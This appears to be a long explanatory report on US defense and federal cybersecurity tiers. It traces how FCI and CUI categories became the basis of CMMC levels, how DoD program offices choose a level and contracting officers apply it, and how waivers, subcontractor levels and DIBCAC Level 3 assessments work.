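Nobody has published good figures on how much each tier costs. The FedRAMP Authorization Act requires regular reviews of what independent assessments cost, and in January 2026 FedRAMP proposed making providers and assessors report those costs. FedRAMP offered not to share the figures or the companies' names unless the law required it, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*. The proposal drew 48 comments from 30 commenters, whose main complaint was that the government should not collect private contract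 prices. Some warned that companies might falsify their reports. FedRAMP dropped the proposal in February.

FedRAMP also dropped a plan to publish the prices of services and assessments in its marketplace. Agencies had welcomed the plan, but almost all the companies that commented on it raised concerns. An agency that wants to know how much more a Class C service costs than a Class B one has to ask the providers.

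There is little evidence on how services are spread across the tiers. FedRAMP had about 660 certified services in July 2026, judging by a test of whether their providers answered its emails. Continuum GRC says the "vast majority" of services were at Moderate, but it gives no numbers. Of the ten services whose providers failed to respond, seven were at Class C, three at Class B and none at Class D. That fits Continuum GRC's claim, but these ten are a poor sample of the whole market.

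FedRAMP expects few commercial services to make the full investment that 20x Class D requires, because much of the work has no use outside government. If FedRAMP is right, agencies with high-impact systems will have few services to choose from, and their authorizing officials will have a strong incentive to accept Class C services with compensating controls. The safety of the data will then depend on how well those controls work.

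## 2010 to 2021: how the kind of information became the basis of CMMC levels

FCI and CUI, the two categories of information that the CMMC levels are based on, are both older than CMMC. President Barack Obama started the CUI program by executive order in 2010, and the agencies that write the government's purchasing rules defined FCI in 2016. DoD first attached certification levels to the two categories in 2020.

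### Federal contract information

DoD, the General Services Administration and NASA, which jointly write the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), added a clause in May 2016 that sets minimum security for contractors' systems. The current version, *52.204-21 Basic Safeguarding of Covered Contractor Information Systems* (2021), counts non-public information as FCI only if it comes from a contract to develop or deliver a product or service. The definition leaves out information that the government gives the public, for example on a website, and simple transactional information, such as the details needed to process a payment.

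The clause lists 15 safeguards:

| Area | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Access | Let only authorized users and devices in; limit users to the functions they are allowed to use; control connections to outside systems; control what goes on public systems |
| Identity | Identify users and devices; verify their identities before giving access |
| Old equipment | Wipe or destroy storage media before disposal or reuse |
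| Premises | Limit physical access; escort visitors, log physical access and manage keys and similar devices |
| Network | Monitor and protect communications at the system's boundaries; keep public-facing parts separate from internal networks |
| Upkeep | Fix flaws promptly; protect against malicious code; update that protection; scan the system and incoming files |

The agencies made the definition broad on purpose. One commenter on their 2012 draft complained that it would cover nearly every system of any business with a single government contract. Others said contractors could not keep track of what the government had already released, and one wanted the government to mark whatever it expected them to protect. The agencies replied in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Basic Safeguarding of Contractor Information Systems* (2016) that a prudent business would take these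 precautions anyway. They also rewrote the rule to protect systems instead of particular documents. If a system holds any FCI, the whole system needs the 15 safeguards, so nobody has to mark FCI or separate it from other information.

Another commenter wanted the agencies to narrow the rule by assessing risks and weighing costs against benefits. The agencies answered that this kind of analysis suited CUI, which needs stronger protection. But they had themselves made a single judgment about harm that covered all FCI in every contract. They left out staff training, penetration testing, incident reporting and encryption of stored data because they did not consider FCI sensitive enough to justify these requirements.

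Under *Subpart 4.19* of the FAR, contracting officers must insert the clause whenever a contractor or subcontractor "may have" FCI on its systems. The agencies expected the person drafting the contract's requirements to know whether this condition was met, because the contracting officer might lack the technical expertise. The clause applies even to small contracts, including a consulting contract with one person, but not to purchases of commercial off-the-shelf products, which the agencies thought unlikely to put FCI on a contractor's system. The government has since been reorganizing the FAR, and the Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026) lists basic safeguarding under a new part on information and supply chain security.

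### Controlled unclassified information

Before 2010, agencies invented their own labels for sensitive unclassified documents. The executive branch used more than 100 different markings, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023), its proposed rule for the current version of CMMC. Some documents got too little protection, while agencies restricted others without good reason, often under policies the public could not see.

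Obama tried to fix both problems with Executive Order 13556, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (Federal Register, 2010). He gave agencies 180 days to list the types of information they wanted to control and to cite a law, regulation or government-wide policy for each. The National Archives would approve the categories and publish them in a registry. It could settle conflicts between categories, but it could not reject information that had a proper legal basis. Agencies were not to designate information as CUI if there was significant doubt about whether it should be.

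The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016) turned the order into detailed regulations, 32 CFR Part 2002. *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), the text of those regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition, sets two conditions for information to be CUI. The government, or someone acting for it, must have created or possessed the information. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or specifically permit agencies to control it.

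A law can indirectly permit an agency to treat a type of record as CUI by letting the agency withhold it or exempting the agency from disclosing it. An agency head's general authority to make decisions or assess risks is not enough, so an official cannot make a document CUI just because they believe it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The General Services Administration's *CUI Guide* (2024) likewise instructs the agency's staff that a new category needs an authority that calls for protecting the information.

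Part 2002 divides CUI into two kinds. For CUI Specified, the underlying law or policy sets out particular ways of handling the information. For CUI Basic, it does not, so agencies use a standard set of controls. Part 2002 also sets the moderate minimum for the confidentiality of CUI Basic on federal systems.

The machine shop receives the drawings only to make brackets, so an agency cannot simply impose its own system's controls on the shop. For companies in that position, agencies must generally use NIST's SP 800-171, the source of CMMC's 110 requirements. To protect the same drawing, an agency's network may therefore have to meet the moderate baseline while the shop's has to meet the 110 requirements. Part 2002 lets an agency and a company agree on stronger protection for CUI Basic, which left room for tiers with requirements beyond those 110.

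### The CUI Registry and its Defense group

The CUI Registry lists each category with its legal basis and marking. In April 2018 the National Archives dropped subcategories and began grouping categories by subject. According to the *CUI Registry* change log, the groups are only for display and "are not used to control CUI".

The Archives created the Defense group that September, with four categories:

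- Controlled Technical Information
- DoD Critical Infrastructure Security Information
- Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information
- Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information - Defense

DoD later used this group to help decide whether a contractor with CUI needs a private assessor, although the Archives had not set it up for that purpose.

For a machine shop, Controlled Technical Information is likely to matter most. It covers technical information with a military or space application if there are controls on who may use or share it. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* gives engineering drawings, specifications, process sheets and source code as examples. NC State University's guide for researchers, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, shows that export-controlled information has a separate category and marking. That category was not among the four in the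 Defense group. A military drawing under export control could belong to both categories.

### Which side of the line a document falls on

Small differences in where a document came from, or who has already seen it, can change its category.

| Document | Category | Reason | Who marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished delivery schedule from DoD | FCI | The government provided it under a contract | Nobody has to |
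| Bank details on the shop's invoice | Neither | Simple transactional information | Nobody |
| DoD drawing of a military part, with limits on sharing | CUI | Controlled Technical Information | DoD |
| Drawing of a standard bolt in a public catalog | Neither | Already lawfully public | Nobody |
| Export-controlled drawing that DoD supplies | CUI | Export rules require controls | DoD, or the agency that first designated it |
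| Export-controlled drawing the shop made for a private customer | Neither | No connection to the government | Nobody under the CUI rules, though export law still applies |
| Public brochure about the truck | Neither | The government released it | Nobody, and an agency may not mark it as CUI |

The agency that designates information as CUI must mark it before sharing it. If the agency fails to mark it, the information is still CUI and the company that receives it must still protect it. A company therefore cannot assume that an unmarked drawing is unrestricted. Part 2002 requires agencies to provide a contact for questions about missing or incorrect markings, and a process for challenging whether something is CUI.

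Drawings that the shop produces for DoD are harder to mark, because they can be CUI before any official has seen them. Part 2002 binds companies only through their contracts and other agreements, so the shop has to rely on its contract to know what to mark. A mistake can lead to the wrong CMMC level, because the program office starts from the information's category.

### One standard for all CUI, and three depths of checking

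DoD had security rules for contractors well before it had tiers. In 2013 it required them to protect controlled technical information with selected NIST controls for federal systems. In 2015 it told contractors with CUI to switch to SP 800-171 by the end of 2017. These duties are in DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in DoD's supplement to the FAR. The clause also requires contractors to report cyber incidents and pass the same duties on to subcontractors that handle CUI.

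The Department of Defense's *Safeguarding covered defense information and cyber incident reporting* (2022) requires "adequate security", defined as protection in proportion to the consequences and probability of a loss. Despite that definition, the minimum was the same 110 requirements for every contractor with CUI, regardless of how much harm a leak could cause.

When it submitted an offer, a company promised to follow the 110 requirements. It could meet this obligation with a security plan and a list of the work it still had to do, and the clause set no enforceable deadline for finishing. DoD did not check compliance before awarding the contract. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) cites a 2018 industry survey in which 36% of responding contractors were unaware of the clause and 45% had not read SP 800-171. DoD acknowledged that such surveys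 covered only a small part of the industry, but its Inspector General had found similar problems.

The 2020 document was an interim rule, which took effect that November without the usual public comment beforehand. It introduced CMMC and, for use in the meantime, three grades of assessment against the 110 requirements.

| Assessment | Who does it | What it involves | DoD's confidence in the score | Estimated cost to a small company |
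|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The company | Reviewing its own security plan | Low | $75 |
| Medium | The government | Reading the company's documents and discussing them with its staff | Medium | $909 |
| High | The government | The same, plus verifying that the measures are in place | High | $50,676 |

A company started with 110 points and subtracted a set value for each requirement it had not met. It needed at least a Basic assessment from the past three years to win a contract involving CUI, but the rule did not require a minimum score. After the award, DoD could choose a Medium or High assessment if the program was critical or the information especially sensitive. DoD expected to do about 200 Medium and 110 High assessments a year.

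These grades are easy to confuse with FIPS 199's low, moderate and high. A High assessment meant that DoD had examined a company closely, so DoD could have high confidence in even a very bad score. The sensitivity of the information affected how thoroughly DoD checked a company but not the requirements the company had to meet. DoD later made a similar distinction within CMMC Level 2.

### The five levels of CMMC 1.0

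CMMC 1.0 added tiers to the requirements themselves. It also measured a company's "maturity", or how far it had made security part of its regular routines. To reach a level, a company needed both the security practices and the maturity processes for that level. Private assessors checked companies at all five levels, and companies could not pass by promising to meet the remaining requirements later.

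| Level | Existing requirements | Added practices | Maturity processes | Information | Small businesses expected over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 from the FAR clause | 0 | 0 | No CUI | 97,992 |
| 2 | 65 of the 110 | 7 | 2 | None of its own | 16,334 |
| 3 | All 110 | 20 | 3 | CUI | 48,999 |
| 4 | All 110 | 46 | 4 | More sensitive CUI | 33 |
| 5 | All 110 | 61 | 5 | More sensitive CUI | 33 |

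The most common choice depended on whether a company had CUI. A company without it needed Level 1, and a company with it needed at least Level 3. Levels 4 and 5 added protection against advanced persistent threats. Whether a company needed one of them depended on the sensitivity of the information associated with a program or technology, but the interim rule gave no test for sensitivity. DoD estimated that a small company's one-time engineering costs would be $26,214 for Level 3 and $938,336 for Level 4.

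DoD described Level 2 as an optional step for companies on their way to Level 3. It did not correspond to any kind of information, because a Level 2 company still could not handle CUI and a company without CUI needed only Level 1. The levels were therefore used both to set the protection a contract needed and to track a company's progress.

DoD also considered a looser Level 5, in which companies could choose which of the added requirements to meet. It noted as a drawback that companies with the same certificate would then have different protections.

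### The redesign to three levels

DoD received about 750 public comments on CMMC 1.0 and began an internal review in March 2021. That November it announced CMMC 2.0, which removed Levels 2 and 4, leaving three levels, and also removed the maturity processes.

Level 1 kept its 15 requirements, but companies would now assess themselves. The old Level 3 became Level 2 and lost its 20 added practices, leaving only the 110 requirements that contractors with CUI already had to meet. In the Department of Defense's 2023 proposal, the new top level added 24 requirements, compared with the 61 practices added by the old Level 5.

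After these changes, every level corresponded to a kind of information, with FCI leading to Level 1 and CUI to Level 2. The levels no longer reflected a company's stage of development. This made the program office's job simpler, since it knows what information a contract involves but may know little about how well each bidder is managed. DoD gave up some evidence about whether a company would maintain its security between assessments, but it added a requirement that a senior company official confirm every year that the company still complies.

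DoD still had to decide who would check a company at Level 2 and which CUI needed Level 3, and looking up the information's category was not enough to settle either question. The CUI Registry has no "critical" category, and the 2023 proposal described the added requirements as being for "certain priority programs". For Level 3, DoD therefore had to judge how much the information mattered.

### Legal category and harm can give different answers

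CMMC's lower levels depend on the legal category of the information, while FIPS 199 ratings depend on how much harm a security failure would cause. The two methods often agree. For example, a weapon drawing is likely to be CUI, and leaking it could do serious harm.

Suppose a company delivers oxygen to a military hospital and keeps the delivery schedule on its own computers. If nothing in the CUI Registry covers the schedule, it is FCI, so the contract is at Level 1. If the hospital kept the schedule on its own system, officials using FIPS 199 would ask what would happen if an intruder changed the dates or made the schedule unavailable. Patients could die, so the officials would rate both integrity and availability high.

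Moving the oxygen contract to Level 2 would not fully solve the problem, because agencies use SP 800-171 to protect the confidentiality of CUI. The 15 safeguards for FCI help prevent tampering, but the agencies that wrote them said they were not specifically concerned with availability. The hospital would have to deal with the availability risk another way, such as by requiring a backup supplier.

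The legal category can also require more protection than the likely harm would. An older version of the registry, preserved as the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, has a category for information about farmers' operations and land. Suppose the Department of Agriculture shares one farmer's planting records with DoD, which passes them to a company planning a new runway. If the records fall within that category, the company needs Level 2 and its 110 requirements. A leak might do the farmer only minor harm, which would be low under FIPS 199's definitions. But if the records were CUI Basic, a federal agency could not use that low rating even on its own systems, because Part 2002 sets the minimum at moderate.

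Categories suit a program as large as CMMC because thousands of program offices do not each have to decide what counts as "serious" harm. A company can also look up a category and challenge a designation. The requirement for a legal basis stops cautious officials from restricting information simply because it worries them, one of the problems Obama set out to fix.

However, the CUI categories can be out of date. When someone recognizes that a new kind of technical information is dangerous, an official using FIPS 199 can raise its rating immediately. Under the CUI rules, the official has to find an existing law, regulation or policy that covers the information, or wait for a new one. The National Archives does add categories to the registry, including nine provisional ones in September 2018 and one for operations security in April 2020. But until a category covers the new information, a contractor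 that receives it under an ordinary DoD contract needs only Level 1.

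## 2024 and 2025: how a program office chooses a CMMC level and a contracting officer applies it

A bidder that knows a drawing is CUI still can't tell exactly which CMMC status it needs until someone at DoD chooses a level for the contract and puts it in the solicitation. DoD gave that choice to program offices in its program rule of October 2024 and explained how to make it in a memo dated January 15, 2025. Its purchasing rule of September 2025 covers what contracting officers do with the chosen level.

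This section describes the procedure as it stood before July 2026, when the Department of Defense suspended the planned move to the upper levels under its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*.

### From five factors to a decision sequence

In section 170.5 of the program rule, 32 CFR Part 170, the Department of Defense makes program managers and requiring activities responsible for choosing the level. It tells them to weigh factors that include:

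- how critical the related military capability is
- the type of acquisition program or technology
- the threat of losing the FCI or CUI that the work will involve
- the impact if someone exploits weaknesses in the contractor's security
- other relevant policies and factors, including guidance from the milestone decision authority (the official who approves a program's move from one stage to the next)

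DoD does not rank these factors, and program offices may consider others. Elsewhere in the same rule, DoD tells them to choose based on whether the contractor will handle FCI or CUI. Two program offices with similar contracts could reasonably choose different levels if they relied only on the regulation.

The January 2025 memo makes the choice more predictable. It starts with the kind of information and sets a minimum for each.

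| Information on the contractor's systems | Minimum level |
|---|---|
| FCI only | Level 1 (Self) |
| CUI from outside the CUI Registry's Defense group | Level 2 (Self) |
| CUI from the Defense group | Level 2 (C3PAO) |
| CUI that meets DoD's criteria for extra protection | Level 3 (DIBCAC) |

According to the Department of Defense briefing *CMMC Level Determination*, CUI that meets more than one of the criteria takes the highest level that applies. This works much like the high-water mark for federal systems. One critical drawing is enough to put a contract at Level 3, even if everything else the contractor receives is routine.

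By 2025, the Defense group had grown from four categories to five with the addition of Privileged Safety Information. For CUI outside the group, such as personnel records, a program manager can still raise the level by requiring a private assessment if the risk to the information's confidentiality, integrity or availability is high, according to Crowell & Moring's *An Un[waiver]ing Commitment to CMMC* (2025). Program managers cannot go below the minimum for Defense CUI, however little damage they expect from a leak.

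DoD estimates suggest that few companies will self-assess at Level 2. Camejo (2025), in *CMMC Level and Assessment Requirements for Defense Contractors*, cites DoD figures showing that 63% of defense contractors handle only FCI, 35% handle CUI from the Defense group and 2% handle only other CUI. On those figures, about 95% of the companies with CUI would need an outside assessment. A program office's most consequential decision is therefore usually whether the contract involves CUI. Camejo, who writes for a security consultancy, adds that many contractors have prepared for a higher level than they need because they misunderstand what CUI is.

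DoD requires no CMMC level for contracts that are exclusively for commercial off-the-shelf products, or for purchases at or below the micro-purchase threshold, the government's ceiling for very small purchases. The memo does extend CMMC to grants and other agreements that the FAR does not cover. *How Will DoW Determine Which Level of CMMC Applies to My Agreement* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, questioned whether DoD's new leadership would insist on that extension and expected program offices to decide case by case.

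### The criteria for Level 3

Under the program rule, DoD will generally reserve Level 3 for its most critical programs and technologies. The memo lists three situations in which CUI may need Level 3 protection.

The first is CUI about a breakthrough, unique or advanced technology, such as a new kind of sensor.

Another factor that can justify Level 3 is a large collection of CUI in a single information system or IT environment. Suppose a company stores drawings for 40 vehicles. The drawings for any one vehicle might not justify Level 3, but an intruder who got into the company's network could take all of them.

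DoD calls the remaining situation "ubiquity", meaning that an attack on one system would create weaknesses across the department. This could apply to a company that maintains the same software for hundreds of bases, since an attacker who learned the software's flaws could exploit them at every base.

Camejo describes these criteria as much more subjective than the rest of the sequence. DoD does not define how much CUI counts as a significant collection or how advanced a technology must be to qualify. The memo refers program managers to a guidebook that Camejo could not find online in August 2025. In a separate briefing, DoD describes Level 3 information as CUI that the program manager deems critical or high-value.

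Collections are especially hard to assess because a program manager sees one contract at a time. The manager may know that the contract involves 12 drawings but not that the winning bidder already holds 5,000 from other programs. A federal agency rating its own system has less of this problem because its officials can list everything the system holds.

DoD expects few companies to need Level 3, the top level. The briefing estimates about 1,500, compared with 75,000 at Level 2 and 140,000 at Level 1. More than two-thirds of the Level 3 companies may be small businesses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 3* (2025).

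### What the contracting officer decides

Contracting officers do not choose the CMMC level, although they issue the solicitation and fill in the blank where the level appears. The Department of Defense said so several times when it answered public comments on the purchasing rule, writing that contracting officers "do not determine the required CMMC level".

The contracting officer's first duty is to copy the level chosen by the program office into the solicitation and the contract. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification*, the subpart of DoD's purchasing regulations that covers the program, requires this. The officer fills in a blank in the contract clause with one of four terms: CMMC Level 1 (Self), Level 2 (Self), Level 2 (C3PAO) or Level 3 (DIBCAC). DoD added the blank after a commenter asked for it.

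Next, the contracting officer checks each prospective winner. Bidders must submit the ten-character code that DoD assigned to the assessment of each system on which they will handle FCI or CUI. The officer looks up the codes in DoD's Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS) and confirms that each system has a current status at the required level or higher. The officer also confirms that the company's annual confirmation of compliance is current. DoD expects each check to take about five minutes.

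The check is pass or fail. A company gets no credit for holding a higher level than the contract requires, and the officer cannot overlook a missing status in exchange for a good price. A conditional status is enough for an award at Level 2 or Level 3, but not at Level 1. The officer repeats the check before extending the contract or exercising an option, which is the government's right to buy more on terms already agreed.

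This check depends on the bidder naming every relevant system. A company that forgot to mention a laptop containing drawings could pass until someone discovered the omission.

DoD also left it unclear which level applies to systems that hold only FCI. The purchasing rule requires the solicitation's level for each system that will handle FCI or CUI. Read literally, the rule would require Level 2 for a Level 2 contractor's billing system that held FCI but no CUI. Several commenters asked DoD to state that such a system needs only Level 1. DoD declined, saying it wrote the rule for contracting officers, who do not choose levels. It added that it does not intend to force all FCI onto systems certified for CUI.

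Contracting officers have more discretion over older contracts. For a contract that DoD awarded before November 10, 2025, the officer may seek to add a CMMC requirement, but the contractor must agree and receive something in return. The program office still chooses the level. The officer could also add the CMMC clause to a solicitation that was already open on that date, as long as the award came later.

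### No required record of the reasons

One commenter wanted program managers to document why they had chosen a level, so that they would not just use a default. Others raised the lack of oversight of program managers. DoD treated both as outside the scope of the purchasing rule. Several commenters wanted the CMMC Program Office or a senior acquisition office to approve CMMC requirements in certain types of contracts during the phase-in. DoD replied that the program rule has no such approval process.

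Unlike an agency rating its own system, a program office can choose a level under CMMC's two rules without writing down its reasons or asking anyone outside the program to review them. This saves time on thousands of contracts but makes errors harder to find, because a reviewer who later sees "Level 2 (Self)" in a contract cannot tell whether the program manager rejected Level 3 or never considered it.

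### Phasing in the levels

DoD planned to introduce the levels over three years, starting on November 10, 2025.

| Phase | Planned start | What DoD intends to require | What DoD may do at its discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Level 1 (Self) or Level 2 (Self) at award | Require Level 2 (C3PAO) instead of Level 2 (Self); apply the self-assessed levels to options on older contracts |
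| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Level 2 (C3PAO) at award, where applicable | Delay Level 2 (C3PAO) until an option; require Level 3 |
| 3 | November 10, 2027 | Level 2 (C3PAO) at award and for options on newer contracts; Level 3 at award | Delay Level 3 until an option |
| 4 | November 10, 2028 | The applicable level in all contracts, including options on older ones | Waivers only |

During the first three phases, a contract may have no CMMC requirement. DoD's documents are not fully consistent about who decides whether to include one. The instructions for the contract clause leave the decision to program managers and requiring activities, but DoD's analysis of the effect on small businesses describes the CMMC Program Office as directing program offices to include the requirement in certain contracts. Under either description, the program office still chooses the level.

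In Phase 1, DoD did not expect program managers to follow the memo's minimum for Defense CUI. In its September 2025 answers to common questions, the Department of War said that solicitations in this phase should focus on self-assessment, with Level 2 (Self) for any CUI. It expected that some contracts involving Defense CUI would require nothing more. A program manager could require a private assessment only if market research suggested that enough bidders and their subcontractors were qualified for adequate competition. The department repeated this advice unchanged in November 2025.

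The number of certified companies could therefore affect a contract's tier. Suppose two program offices each want to share drawings that would do equal damage if stolen. One is buying aircraft parts and finds eight certified bidders through market research. The other is buying parts for an old landing craft and finds only one. The first can require Level 2 (C3PAO), while the second should require only Level 2 (Self).

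DoD did this because few companies could be certified at first. In its program rule, it estimated that private assessors would complete only 135 certification assessments in the first year and 673 in the second, and that 8,350 medium and large companies would eventually need one, not counting small businesses. If every program office with Defense CUI had required a certificate from the start, many solicitations would have attracted one bidder or none.

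Without a certification requirement, DoD has less evidence that a company meets the 110 requirements, which apply either way. Waiting for more companies to get certified before requiring certification can also slow certification down, because a company has less reason to pay for an assessment if program offices will not require one until its competitors are certified.

As a compromise, the Department of War suggested that a program manager could require Level 2 (Self) at award and Level 2 (C3PAO) by the time the department exercises an option. The contractor then has a deadline for the outside assessment and a paying contract to justify the expense, but it handles CUI without that assessment in the meantime.

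### Waivers

A program office that wants to drop a CMMC assessment altogether needs a waiver. Only the program manager or requiring activity can ask for one, so a contractor that wants a waiver has to persuade the program office to request it. The decision comes before the solicitation and the contracting officer's involvement.

The senior buying official of a military service or another part of DoD (the service or component acquisition executive) approves the waiver or delegates the decision. The program manager must first consult that organization's chief information officer. For programs that DoD's top acquisition official oversees, the manager must also consult the program executive officer and the office of the DoD chief information officer, according to Inside Government Contracts.

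A waiver can cover one purchase or a class of purchases. A class waiver must have a planned end date and guidance on bringing certification into later solicitations. Every quarter, three under secretaries and the DoD chief information officer's office receive a report of the contracts DoD awarded under waivers. The report must also identify patterns, such as a type of product with few certified suppliers.

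A waiver removes the assessment but leaves the security requirements in force. For a company with CUI, this largely restores the system DoD had before CMMC, in which contractors promised to comply under DFARS 252.204-7012.

The memo restricts waivers in several ways:

- They are unlikely for Level 1 (Self) or Level 2 (Self), where the company does the assessment itself.
- They may be possible for Level 2 (C3PAO) and Level 3 in rare circumstances, for example when a program office wants bids from companies that do not usually work for DoD.
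- They are not appropriate if the contract requires a cleared defense contractor, a company that the government has approved to handle classified information.
- They are not appropriate for Level 3 work that requires access to both classified and unclassified DoD information.

DoD scrutinizes requests to skip an assessment more closely than the original choice of level. A program manager who considers a technology critical but wants to skip the Level 3 assessment needs an executive's approval. If the manager instead decides that the technology is not critical, they can choose Level 2, and neither rule requires anyone else to approve that decision.

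### Choosing levels for subcontractors

The program office chooses a level for the prime contract only. The prime contractor chooses the levels for its subcontractors, and each subcontractor does the same for the companies it hires, based on the information that each will handle. In its cost estimates, DoD assumed five subcontractors for every prime contractor's offer. On that assumption, another company, not DoD, would choose the level for about five in six businesses that the purchasing rule affects.

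DoD also lets the prime contractor decide what information its subcontractors need. If a subcontractor can do its job without CUI, the prime contractor can keep it at Level 1 by removing the CUI from what it receives. A subcontractor that works only on the prime contractor's systems, and keeps no FCI or CUI on its own systems, does not need an assessment.

Under a Level 3 contract, subcontractors with CUI need at least Level 2 (C3PAO). This minimum can raise the requirement for a supplier that would otherwise need only a self-assessment because its CUI comes from outside the Defense group. But a supplier could also receive the most critical CUI in the contract without having to meet the 24 extra requirements of Level 3. To prevent this, the program office can give more specific instructions, for example in a security classification guide, which explains how to protect each kind of information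 in a program.

Before awarding a subcontract, a prime contractor must make sure the supplier has the required CMMC status. It cannot look this up, because SPRS shows companies only their own records, but suppliers can send a screenshot or a copy of their certificate. Commenters asked for a shared database, and DoD replied that it had no tool for this. DoD has no contract with the subcontractors and told commenters that it would not protect a prime contractor from its suppliers' failures.

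### A night sight and its suppliers

Suppose an Army program office begins planning in early 2026 to buy a new night sight for armored vehicles. It expects to issue the solicitation in January 2027, which would fall in Phase 2 on the original schedule. The sight relies on a new sensor chip with a much longer range than existing ones.

The program manager starts by listing the information that the contractor will handle.

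| Information | Category | Minimum level by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished delivery schedules | FCI | Level 1 (Self) |
| Personnel records of soldiers who will test the sight | CUI outside the Defense group | Level 2 (Self) |
| Drawings of the metal housing | CUI in the Defense group | Level 2 (C3PAO) |
| Design of the sensor chip | CUI in the Defense group, about a breakthrough technology | Level 3 (DIBCAC) |

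The chip design puts the prime contract at Level 3. The factors in section 170.5 also support Level 3: the Army considers night fighting a critical capability, foreign intelligence services want the design, and an enemy who had the design could learn to hide from the sight.

The program manager then looks at the schedule and the market. Phase 2 allows program offices to require Level 3 but does not oblige them to. A company needs a final Level 2 (C3PAO) status, with no requirements left to fix, before DIBCAC will assess it for Level 3. The manager finds four companies that have this status and could be ready in time, which is enough for a competition.

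Suppose a startup with a promising design but no CMMC certificate asks the program office to seek a waiver. The contract will require access to classified test results, so the program manager tells the startup that a waiver is not appropriate. The startup could still take part as a supplier.

The contracting officer enters "CMMC Level 3 (DIBCAC)" in the solicitation. The lowest bid comes from a company that has only Level 2 (C3PAO), so the officer cannot award it the contract. The next-lowest bidder has a conditional Level 3 status with two requirements unmet. The officer confirms the status with the program office and awards this bidder the contract. The company must meet both requirements within 180 days of the date of its conditional status, so it may have much less than 180 days left after the award.

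The winner hires three subcontractors.

| Subcontractor | Information it receives | Level | Who chose the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturer | Chip design | Level 3 (DIBCAC) | The program office, through instructions in the contract |
| Metal fabricator | Housing drawings | Level 2 (C3PAO) | The prime contractor, applying DoD's minimum |
| Crate maker | Delivery schedules | Level 1 (Self) | The prime contractor |

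The usual minimum for the chip manufacturer would have been Level 2 (C3PAO). The program office instead required Level 3 for any company that stores the design, because it foresaw that the design would spend most of its time on the manufacturer's network.

The prime contractor keeps the soldiers' records on its own network. If it sent them to a firm that schedules the tests, that firm would need an assessment by a private assessor because the main contract is at Level 3. The records alone would require only a self-assessment.

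Before signing the subcontracts, the prime contractor collects certificates from the chip manufacturer and the metal fabricator, and an SPRS screenshot from the crate maker. When the Army wants to exercise its first option a year later, the contracting officer checks the prime contractor's status again.

If the office had instead issued the solicitation in March 2026, during Phase 1, it could have required at most Level 2 (C3PAO), because Level 3 was not yet available. If it had found too few certified bidders, the Department of War's advice would have been to use Level 2 (Self). The winner could then have received the chip design based on its own assessment.

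### When a bidder thinks the level is wrong

A bidder that disagrees with the level can start by asking the contracting officer about it before bids are due. The contracting officer cannot change the level alone and must take the question to the program office. One commenter on the purchasing rule asked whether contracting officers could accept bidders' feedback on whether a level was correct. DoD explained who chooses the level but did not address the question about feedback.

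A company that disputes whether a document is CUI can use the challenge process under the CUI regulations if it received the document lawfully. A successful challenge could remove the reason for the level, though perhaps not before bidding closes. The program rule's appeals process, which has a 21-day deadline, covers the results of DIBCAC's assessments, not the choice of level.

The remaining option is a bid protest, a legal challenge to a government purchase. A company can argue to the agency, GAO or the US Court of Federal Claims that a requirement restricts competition more than the agency's needs justify. At GAO, it must generally file before the deadline for bids. The program office would then have to reasonably explain why it chose the level, possibly for the first time in writing.

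A bidder would have difficulty challenging the CMMC level in a solicitation because GAO usually gives agencies wide discretion to define their own needs, especially in national defense. DoD also states in the program rule that CMMC creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a protester would probably have to rely on general procurement law instead of arguing that the program manager misapplied section 170.5. No published bid protest decision appears to address whether a program office chose the right CMMC level.

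Bidders are also much more likely to protest a level that is too high than one that is too low. A company that cannot compete for a contract without a Level 3 certificate has good reason to complain. If a program office chooses Level 1 for a contract that should be at Level 2, every bidder saves money. A company that had already paid for a certificate might object, but GAO generally does not consider arguments that an agency should have made a requirement stricter.

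## 2019 to 2025: why the government assesses the top CMMC tier itself

A company that wants a Level 3 contract has to ask DIBCAC to decide whether it qualifies, and cannot hire an assessor to do so instead. DIBCAC's parent agency, the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), had staff at some contractors' sites before it created the center.

DCMA began checking contractors' cybersecurity in 2016, one contract at a time. In February 2019 Ellen Lord, then DoD's top acquisition official, clarified the agency's role in a memo, and DCMA started to assess whole companies instead. *Building a cybersecurity assessment capability* (Tremblay, 2019) describes how a small group of volunteers, mostly on 120-day assignments, began setting up DCMA's cybersecurity assessment center that June. They advertised 46 permanent jobs and planned for an eventual staff of 274. Their interim leader, Darren King,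 worried about unclassified documents that reveal little individually but a great deal about US weapons when collected.

DIBCAC tested its scoring method in 16 assessments between June and September 2019, including visits to some of DoD's largest contractors. Assessors typically spent a week at a company and about 30 more days on the report (Doubleday, 2020, *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*). They found strong security at large contractors and weaker security at very small ones.

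These visits became the High assessments in DoD's 2020 rule. A contract clause requires companies to give government assessors full access to their facilities, systems and staff. DIBCAC chooses which companies to assess based on the importance of their programs, recent threats and incidents, and requests from DoD's leaders. Any part of DoD can request an assessment, and DIBCAC gives those requests priority.

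The Department of Defense reported in its program rule that DIBCAC had assessed 357 organizations by October 2024, including DoD's major prime contractors. A company that had earned a perfect score on a High assessment before the rule took effect could receive Level 2 (C3PAO) status without hiring a private assessor if the assessment covered the same systems.

### A Level 3 assessment from start to finish

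The chip manufacturer in the night-sight example would start with a private assessor. According to DCMA's web page *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, it would then email DIBCAC and attach its Level 2 certificate once it had a final Level 2 (C3PAO) status for every system in its Level 3 assessment. DIBCAC usually plans its assessments three to six months ahead.

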